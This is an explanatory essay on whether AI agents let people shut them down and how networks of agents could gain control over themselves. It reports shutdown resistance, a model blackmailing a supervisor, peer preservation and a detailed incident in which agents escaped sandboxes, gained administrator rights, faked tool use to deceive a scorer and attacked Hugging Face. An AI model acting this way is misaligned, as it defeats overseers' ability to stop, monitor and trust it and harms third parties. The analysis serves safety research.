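where the agent's own choices don't affect A and the person's own choices don't affect B. Suppose the agent switches from asking to acting in some situation and does better as a result. Its choice can't have changed A, so Φ must have risen. The person gains the same rise in Φ, plus or minus any change in B. One more condition is therefore necessary, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption: B must not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. If it holds, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person.

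The assumption is plausible if questions are only a nuisance, but it could fail if they also benefit the person in a way that Φ leaves out. For Bainbridge's plant operators, an occasional question might be useful practice even when the machine already had the answer.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. Whatever raises the agent's score then raises the person's, so the guarantee holds almost by definition. The difficulty is then in writing a score that lists the unsafe actions correctly.

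Small errors in the score might cause the person a large loss. If each side's reward differs from the shared one by up to κ per step, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, the person's loss can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 points, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments. The 40-point loss is a worst case, and in practice the loss would probably be much smaller.

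In that experiment, an agent learned an efficient path across a grid, and the researchers then put lava on the path. The simulated overseer had no information about the agent's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and the overseer intervened at 28 percent of steps.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two copies of a language model, trained separately on a shared score, played the agent and the human. On average, the agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the model in the human's role oversaw in 99.8 percent of risky situations and 2.7 percent of safe ones. These figures are impressive, but real people, unlike a language model, may get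 bored and pay less attention after many prompts. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people still need to be done.

The person in this game can't stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati left out an override on purpose, to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*, they have a second paper on using pools of human or AI supervisors to oversee a model that its users didn't build and don't fully trust.

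### Do language models let people shut them down?

Language models don't calculate expected utility before each step, so researchers need experiments to find out what they do. The best-known are from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time.

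In that version, the researchers had not told the models to accept shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The investigators suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown, so they varied what the model was told and ran each version 1,000 times.

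| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Told clearly that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the problem because the investigators counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless exploration. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The investigators concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive. In a third of its failures in the first version, Gemini also considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

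The evidence that ambiguity explains the resistance is strong, especially in the last row of the table, where the resistance disappears along with the conflict. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Palisade's clarified instructions didn't remove the behavior completely, and other wordings or settings might bring it back. A result of no failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and at that rate a company that shut down 10,000 agents a day could find about 30 of them resisting.

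A commenter under the post argued that the ambiguity explanation misses the point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what the coffee example predicts, without needing a survival instinct. On this view, a firm instruction outweighs the model's reasoning in one situation but doesn't remove it, and developers can't write such an instruction for every situation in advance. An investigator replied that a reason tied to one task is different from a general tendency to self-preservation, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of such a tendency.

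They agree about most of the facts. The open question is whether clear instructions will keep working as models get better at long tasks. If they do, people can control this behavior with little effort by saying what they want. These experiments can't settle the question, partly because they use 2025 models and a single artificial task.

Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's test could cause significant harm by carrying on, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He also mentions a different test, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. That behaviour is much harder to attribute to a confusing instruction about maths problems, although the scenario was just as artificial.

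Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by University of California researchers, models acted to keep other models running, a behaviour they call peer preservation. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect each other in the training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If models also do this outside the laboratory, it is a problem for any organisation that relies on an orchestrator to stop the agents below it. The organisation could instead use ordinary software to cut off an agent's access directly, so that stopping the agent does not depend on what either model does.

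## How could a network that runs other machines gain control over itself?

Software that cuts off an agent's access works only while people control that software. If a network of agents could rewrite the access rules, and the people who wrote them couldn't restore them, the network would have gained some control over itself. In full, control over itself is a network's power to set any of the following where people can no longer reverse the result:

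- its goals, such as how it weighs the electricity bill against the risk of spoiling food;
- its permissions, meaning which machines, files and accounts its agents can reach;
- its computing resources, meaning the processors, storage and money that keep it running;
- its monitors, meaning the people and programs that see what it does;
- its successors, meaning which model replaces it and what training that model gets;
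- its off switch.

Many web services already start extra servers by themselves when traffic rises. An engineer with a separate account can still shut those servers down, so the services don't control themselves in the sense that worries people. Permissions probably matter most, because they determine who can edit the goals, read the logs, start a training run or send the shutdown command.

*Physical limits of inference* proves that no device can control itself so completely that it could force any answer to any question about its own state. A network could still gain control over itself with much less power than that, because one part of it can set the permissions of the rest.

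### Dennett's drone

In his 2019 Amherst Lecture, Dennett starts with a drone that a pilot flies by remote control, using a screen and buttons. He thinks people have no such pilot inside their heads, watching a screen and moving the body, though they tend to imagine one. He then frees the drone step by step, until the drone is the only agent controlling it.

For this to work, the drone itself needs the pilot's abilities. At a symposium that May, Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish asked how engineers might build up to autonomy. According to Imperfect Cognitions (2019), a philosophy blog, they began with sensors that respond to stimuli and then added a hierarchy of feature detectors. A drone that recognises a runway no longer needs a pilot to look at the picture. If it also corrects for gusts, picks its route and decides whether to fly at all, the pilot has nothing left to do. But if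 the pilot can still take over by radio, the drone isn't fully emancipated until that link stops working or the drone can ignore it.

Dennett describes autonomy as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. He agrees with Sam Harris's remark that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings", but for an unexpected reason. Someone who loves their strings will protect them from anyone who wants to pull them, and so needs to keep their thinking private. This standard is uncomfortable to apply to a network of AI agents, because people keep such systems in check partly by reading their reasoning and editing their goals. A network that hid its reasoning and protected its goals from change would be evading its monitors.

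Engineers deliberately give Dennett's drone control over itself. A network could also take control of itself against its owners' wishes, or its owners could gradually hand over control without meaning to free it.

### Why a network might take control

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

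The thesis covers most of the components of a network's control over itself. An orchestrator with the goal of cutting food losses could do more with extra computing power and wider permissions. A monitor that blocks some of its actions hinders it. A successor with another goal, or anyone who turns the orchestrator off, might undo its work.

How much an agent could gain this way depends on how broad and long-lasting its goal is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee. The refrigeration agent's reason to keep running would similarly end at six on Thursday morning. An orchestrator told to minimise food losses at every warehouse, with no end date, would always have a reason to keep running.

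### What Turner's theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, presented at a conference in 2021). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and ask which actions are best for most possible goals.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off. If it goes right, it can then choose any of three other final states. A reward function gives each of the four states a number, and an optimal agent heads for the highest. Take any four different numbers. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and the highest number lands on "off" in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent goes right. With n states on the right instead of three, the share of assignments that favor going right is

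n / (n + 1).

With 99 states on the right and only the off state on the left, 99 percent of reward functions favor going right. The agent goes right because its favorite state is more likely to be there, not because it dislikes being off. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that, in general, more reward functions favor going right if the map of what the agent can reach that way contains a copy of what it can reach by going left.

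Going right also gives the agent more power by this definition. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent can reach only one state on the left, which is worth 0.5 on average. On the right, it can choose the best of three, which is worth 0.75 on average.

"Most" in these results means most possible reward functions. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, though, and one who gives "off" the highest reward will get an agent that goes left. Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal, that agents in many real tasks can't observe everything relevant, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since argued that training an agent with rewards needn't produce an agent that aims at reward. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later theorems cover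 some policies that fall short of optimal and some agents that learn their own goals. These theorems weaken the objection about optimality, but they don't show which goals training will produce.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. The fork illustrates this gap, because an agent that goes right keeps three options open for itself but doesn't take any away from anyone else, let alone from everyone.

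*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that the idea can't be used to rank every pair of options an agent might face. For example, extra servers might be more useful than extra money for one goal and less useful for another. The paper also argues that the idea predicts behavior better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can get only a little more power may not find it worth the trouble.

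The theorems give us reason to expect some pressure toward self-protection in agents with open-ended goals, but no reason to expect it to outweigh everything else those agents have learned.

### How people might give control away

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control, describes two threats. One is an agent that leaves its original environment and acquires resources by itself. According to the study, current systems haven't fully demonstrated the abilities this requires, though the gap is narrowing rapidly. The other is an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that optimises beyond what anyone intended, which requires only abilities that already exist.

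Their 14 interviews with security and AI experts also support a less dramatic explanation for how people lose control. As agents prove useful, the people in charge review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This fits the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions such as companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions can ignore people more easily, and people lose influence over them. Ordinary competition could cause this, even without a hostile AI system or a single breakthrough.

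When people lose influence in one area, they also become more likely to lose it in others. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on workers, so workers may find it harder to get rules that would slow automation. Each company and official can act sensibly and still contribute to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this as a risk arising from many agents, in which small disruptions accumulate until some critical event. In its pathway, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. A government could prevent that last step by taxing the automated companies and paying everyone an income, but people who live on such payments might still have little say over their size.

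Critics have questioned whether the decline would be so smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious gap, because people who are losing their jobs still have votes, unions and the ability to block roads, and they may use them long before they lose all influence. An economic crisis could also cut off the investment that AI development relies on.

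AI systems that really serve their users might warn them, but a truthful warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A manager could ask an honest assistant whether to keep the human planners and hear that every competitor has saved money by letting theirs go. Even a manager who knows where this leads may be unable to stop it alone.

### Handing over the cold stores

The same thing could happen inside one company, as in this invented example. A company runs 400 cold stores, which hold food for several cities and vaccines for their hospitals. At first, its network of agents only gives advice. People can reverse five things without the network's cooperation: the compressor schedule, the permissions, the monitoring, the choice of each new version, and the power to its servers.

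| What the company hands over | The good reason | Why people can't reverse it alone | What people can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | All five |
| Scheduling | It cuts the electricity bill by a tenth | The planners leave, and nobody else can schedule 400 sites | Permissions, monitoring, successors, power |
| Permissions | Food thawed while a repair agent waited for someone to grant it access | The network holds the only working administrator account | Monitoring, successors, power |
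| Monitoring | Its software catches far more faults than tired staff do | Staff see only the readings that the network forwards | Successors, power |
| Training successors | Only the network knows the equipment well enough to write the tests | Engineers can't judge a new version, and nobody kept the old ones | Power |

The company can still cut the network's power, but that would also stop the compressors. Suppose the company has 400 cold stores, each of which keeps its contents safe for one day without cooling, and 20 crews that can each restart two sites a day by hand. The crews would save the stock at 40 sites and lose it at the other 360. The company would have to think the network was doing more harm than that before shutting it down. It would have to judge that harm from the network's own reports, so handing over the monitoring also made the power switch less useful.

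The company could have kept each of these steps reversible with an administrator password in a safe, some thermometers on a separate system, a copy of last year's model, and enough trained staff for a yearly drill. These backups cost money and look wasteful while the network works well. The company therefore loses control of the schedule when it cancels the drill or the last planner retires, possibly years after the network took over scheduling.

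If the network has no goal concerning its own monitoring, then people have lost control of the monitoring without the network gaining it. But the network does control which versions succeed it. It writes tests that favor versions with low running costs because low running costs are its target, and with a different target it would have passed different versions. Its present goal therefore determines what will run the cold stores next year. The engineers can't change that, even though the network never planned to escape.

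### How far AI has come in building AI

The last handover in the table has a real counterpart in AI companies, which use their current models to help build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of this work its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task at AL4 if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured at AL5.

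Anthropic made these measurements itself, largely with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings could easily be too high or too low, but if the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to be just noise.

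The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. Another system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and about 50 of these reach a person. People could hardly read many more, but this leaves software doing nearly all the monitoring. Anthropic's staff can still replace that software, whereas the staff of the cold stores could no longer replace theirs.

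### When the feedback would sustain itself

If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress might accelerate by itself. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that some use the term for any feedback and others only for full autonomy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks more narrowly when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating if human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

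Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Let C be the capabilities of the resulting AI, and let Ȧ be the speed at which A improves. Write ε(Y, X) for the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1 percent. In the simplest version of their model with AI in the loop, acceleration sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

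The first term covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product is the AI loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

For example, suppose the first term is 0.4. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the total is 1.2 and growth speeds up. A fairly ordinary improvement in research tools can therefore be enough to cross the threshold.

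Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has not yet reached this stage. By their calculation, each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 percent per point, though it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI.

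Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay there. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step to 5 units lowers the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it to zero lowers the total to 50. Efficiency can then at most double, unless AI starts helping with the other step too. Shortages of data, chips for experiments or human research judgment could also hold progress back. And AI might get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at anything else.

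Newer evidence suggests a stronger effect. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and METR attributed most of it to AI. It saw no sign of significant bottlenecks.

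Both findings can be true, because progress can accelerate while people keep adding staff and chips, then slow when they stop. The 9 percent estimate also covers a longer period than METR's. But the newer finding is hard for outsiders to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledging that the company had redacted a lot. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

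METR found that human researchers remain in control of the process. Speeding it up wouldn't by itself change that, because people could automate all of the research and still decide whether to release the result. But they would have less time to decide. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so each new model followed the last within a couple of months. If a careful safety review takes longer than that, the model will be replaced before reviewers finish.

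Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that people might be more likely to lose control if AI systems could fully build their own successors. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep up, and they propose measures to track this.

### Hardware, rivals and the missing will

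A network that escaped its owners would still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which is a strong objection to the idea that it could simply take control and keep it. Bollinger and colleagues add that the reasoning of the most capable agents passes through a few cloud providers, which makes those providers the best place to detect a runaway system. Agents can use machines they don't own, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, but a network that runs on stolen computing power has to keep its victims from noticing.

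The objection is much weaker if people have given control away. The owners of the cold stores still had the power switch, but they could no longer use it without ruining the food.

Competition among AI systems, and among the companies and governments that run them, would make it harder for any one network to gain the nearly absolute power that would make power-seeking most attractive. But competition makes it expensive to keep planners, spare thermometers and yearly drills that a rival has already cut. Rivals that run copies of the same model are also a poor check on one another.

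A machine can escape control without having a will, so Samuel's reply to Wiener, that machines have none, matters less here than it might seem. The agent in Turner's example avoids being switched off without any wish to survive, and nothing in the cold stores has to want to escape. *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) recommends building AI tools with no conscience and no fear of death, instead of humanlike agents. That is sensible advice against machines that would fight for their own survival, but the cold-store network already has no conscience or fear of death. Dennett himself worried less that machines would come to rule over people than that people would come to depend on them too much (NHPR, 2017).

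## Have AI agents already taken control of the machines they ran on?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly made themselves administrators of machines that the company was using to contain them. They kept these powers for hours or days before OpenAI revoked them. So agents have already controlled some of the machines they ran on, but no public evidence shows them gaining the kind of lasting control over themselves that the cold-store network gained.

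### What counts as losing control

People use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel on AI defined it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. That count presumably includes many agents that only broke a rule, since it is unlikely that people lost the ability to stop an AI system eleven times a day.

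*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a more precise vocabulary. An agent makes a series of attempts, and its run can end in three ways. It can complete the task as approved, stop safely (for instance by telling a person that the task is impossible), or cause an effect outside its permitted scope, which Bouke calls scope escape. If a barrier blocks an attempt to leave the scope, the run continues and the attempt is recorded separately.

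This vocabulary describes what the agent did, but not whether people could put it right. Three situations are easy to confuse here:

- In an unauthorised act, an agent does something its operator didn't permit. People may still be able to stop it whenever they like.
- In a failed intervention, people try to stop or restrict the agent and it carries on anyway.
- In an irrecoverable system, nobody can stop the agents or restore the machines any more.

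An unauthorised act alone doesn't meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control, but a failed intervention usually does, because it shows that people couldn't rely on their means of stopping the system. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

### Notes in a package service

The agents at OpenAI worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments that isolated them from each other and, in most cases, from the internet. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble started there during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

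On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on files the agent couldn't open without the internet. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began writing their own, and the service gradually became a message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything to leave messages there, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

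Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test and the message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

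OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents on 27 June, but it didn't try until July. The package service broke down under the agents' traffic late on 4 July, and responders discovered that someone had taken it over. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service with tighter limits. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

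This intervention failed. The responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents found others. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

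### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what the agents did next. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

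In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours, the agents on the board had a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they started several large projects to deceive it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents were trying to evade.

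One agent became an orchestrator, although no person had given it that role. It divided the work into projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from the orchestrator, directly or through other agents. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help everyone else. The agents also developed signals such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to avoid damaging each other's work, but coordination sometimes failed and led to conflict.

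The chains of delegation described earlier began with a person's request. Here, OpenAI had asked each agent to pass its own test, but nobody had asked the agents to research cheating together. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even so, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board quickly joined in.

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after a new alert on 19 July and a match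 between stolen credentials on 20 July, twelve days after the agents got back onto the internet.

METR's account has limits. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the three relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says it can't rule out that these agents misled it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

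### What the agents held inside OpenAI

The agents' access to OpenAI's own machines has received less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, but it matters more to the question of control. All times in the table are UTC.

| When | What agents held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 5 July | Administrator rights over the package service, and later the ability to run their own commands on it | The service broke down, and OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it |
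| 13 July | Administrator rights over the rebuilt service | OpenAI didn't notice, and the key that the agents had stolen still worked six days later |
| 19 July | Administrator rights over the service again, and over the cluster of cloud machines that ran it | OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and later rebuilt the whole cluster |

By Dennett's definition, the agents controlled the package service while they were its administrators. They could install programs on it, create accounts, and change what it supplied to other users. In July, some agents replaced a trusted item in its store with one of their own so that a target machine in their test would load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

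On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for that tool. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI began to stop the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning. People were slow to intervene, but their override worked. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any attempt to use the stolen credentials to switch off the monitoring.

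In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. Six days later, it found another version still running and shut that down too.

The agents' control over themselves was much less consistent. They changed their own permissions and used computing resources outside their sandboxes, but had less success with their monitors. METR found that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained faked tool use, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases it noticed were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile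 with METR's finding unless the two are describing different logs or different attempts.

Nothing in either report suggests that the agents could choose what OpenAI trained next or keep themselves running. On 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. If the agents had been able to keep themselves running, they would presumably have done so.

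### Did OpenAI lose a "big chunk" of its computing?

In November 2026, Stuart Russell told a conference in India that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". According to Hindustan Times, he said AI agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken control of a large part of OpenAI.

Russell is right that agents literally took control of some of OpenAI's machines, because they had administrator rights over a cluster. But the public record doesn't establish how much of OpenAI's infrastructure they controlled. OpenAI's report doesn't give the share of its computing power involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that models compromised "parts of" its internal research infrastructure. The company also says that its products and customer data were unaffected, which makes "a large part of OpenAI"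 sound too broad.

The agents were administrators of the package service two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. When agents took over the service again on 19 July, some of them ran on a different internal model, in a separate test. These had found tools and key material that the earlier agents had left in the service's storage.

This is arguably more worrying than a return of the same agents. Stopping a run ends its agents but leaves their files in place, and a new group can use those files without planning to continue the old group's work. It also means people could have interrupted the chain by replacing one key.

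Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent check of this part of the story. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the reported size of the compromise on 19 July comes from OpenAI's own account, and Russell hasn't published any better information.

### Impossible tasks and agents that keep trying

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test. These made up 22 percent of the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as the others:

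(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Bouke's model helps to explain why. Let a be the chance that an agent's next attempt goes outside its scope, and b the chance that the barrier fails to stop it. The chance of escape on each attempt is then e = a × b. Let g be the chance that the agent gives up safely instead. If the task is impossible and nobody steps in, the chance that the agent escapes within K attempts is

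e / (e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)ᴷ].

Suppose that 2 percent of attempts go outside the scope. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| The barrier fails | The agent gives up, per attempt | Escapes within 100 attempts | Escapes eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Never | 63% | 100% |
| Half the time | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| Half the time | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| One time in 20 | Never | 10% | 100% |

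Within 100 attempts, an agent that is quite willing to give up is about as safe as one behind a barrier ten times as strong. With no limit on attempts, only the willingness to give up makes it safer. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Bouke cites another benchmark of impossible tasks, where letting agents abort reduced cheating from 54 percent to 9 percent.

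The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is about 63 percent. At OpenAI, the chances weren't independent, because an agent that found a way out could post it on the board, and hundreds of others could then use it.

Bouke also examined 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of them, the environment had let the agent's action take effect. This is only weak evidence that barriers matter as much as the agents' behavior, because companies are less likely to publish reports of attempts that their barriers blocked.

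### Is a shared message board enough?

OpenAI says its agents had learned in training to collaborate through improvised channels, which raises the question of whether other companies' agents would do the same. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the start of the incident with a different company's model.

In one experiment, 70 agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers on a network with no internet access. Half of them couldn't finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note, had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited using it. In the control condition, the board still existed, but that line listed a read-only copy of some files instead.

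With the board listed, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it, the first within about a minute. In the control condition, none of the 70 agents posted anything. A difference this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Since the conditions differed by a single line, this is good evidence that mentioning the board caused the agents to use it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agents will coordinate. Agents asked for help, but none of those that held other agents' keys opened the board, so nobody received the missing key and no joint work followed. The experiment also gave them a board, whereas OpenAI's agents had only a package service and had to think of using it as a board. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026), agents worked alongside simulated peers, and asking other agents for help was the hardest step of the incident to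 reproduce.

Wang and colleagues also tried a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key (78 percent) posted anyway, compared with 31 percent when there was no rule. The runs with the rule also had more agents and an added sentence about scoring, either of which could have increased posting, so the comparison doesn't establish that the rule backfired. Still, a written rule isn't a reliable barrier, and keeping shared services out of the sandbox is safer.

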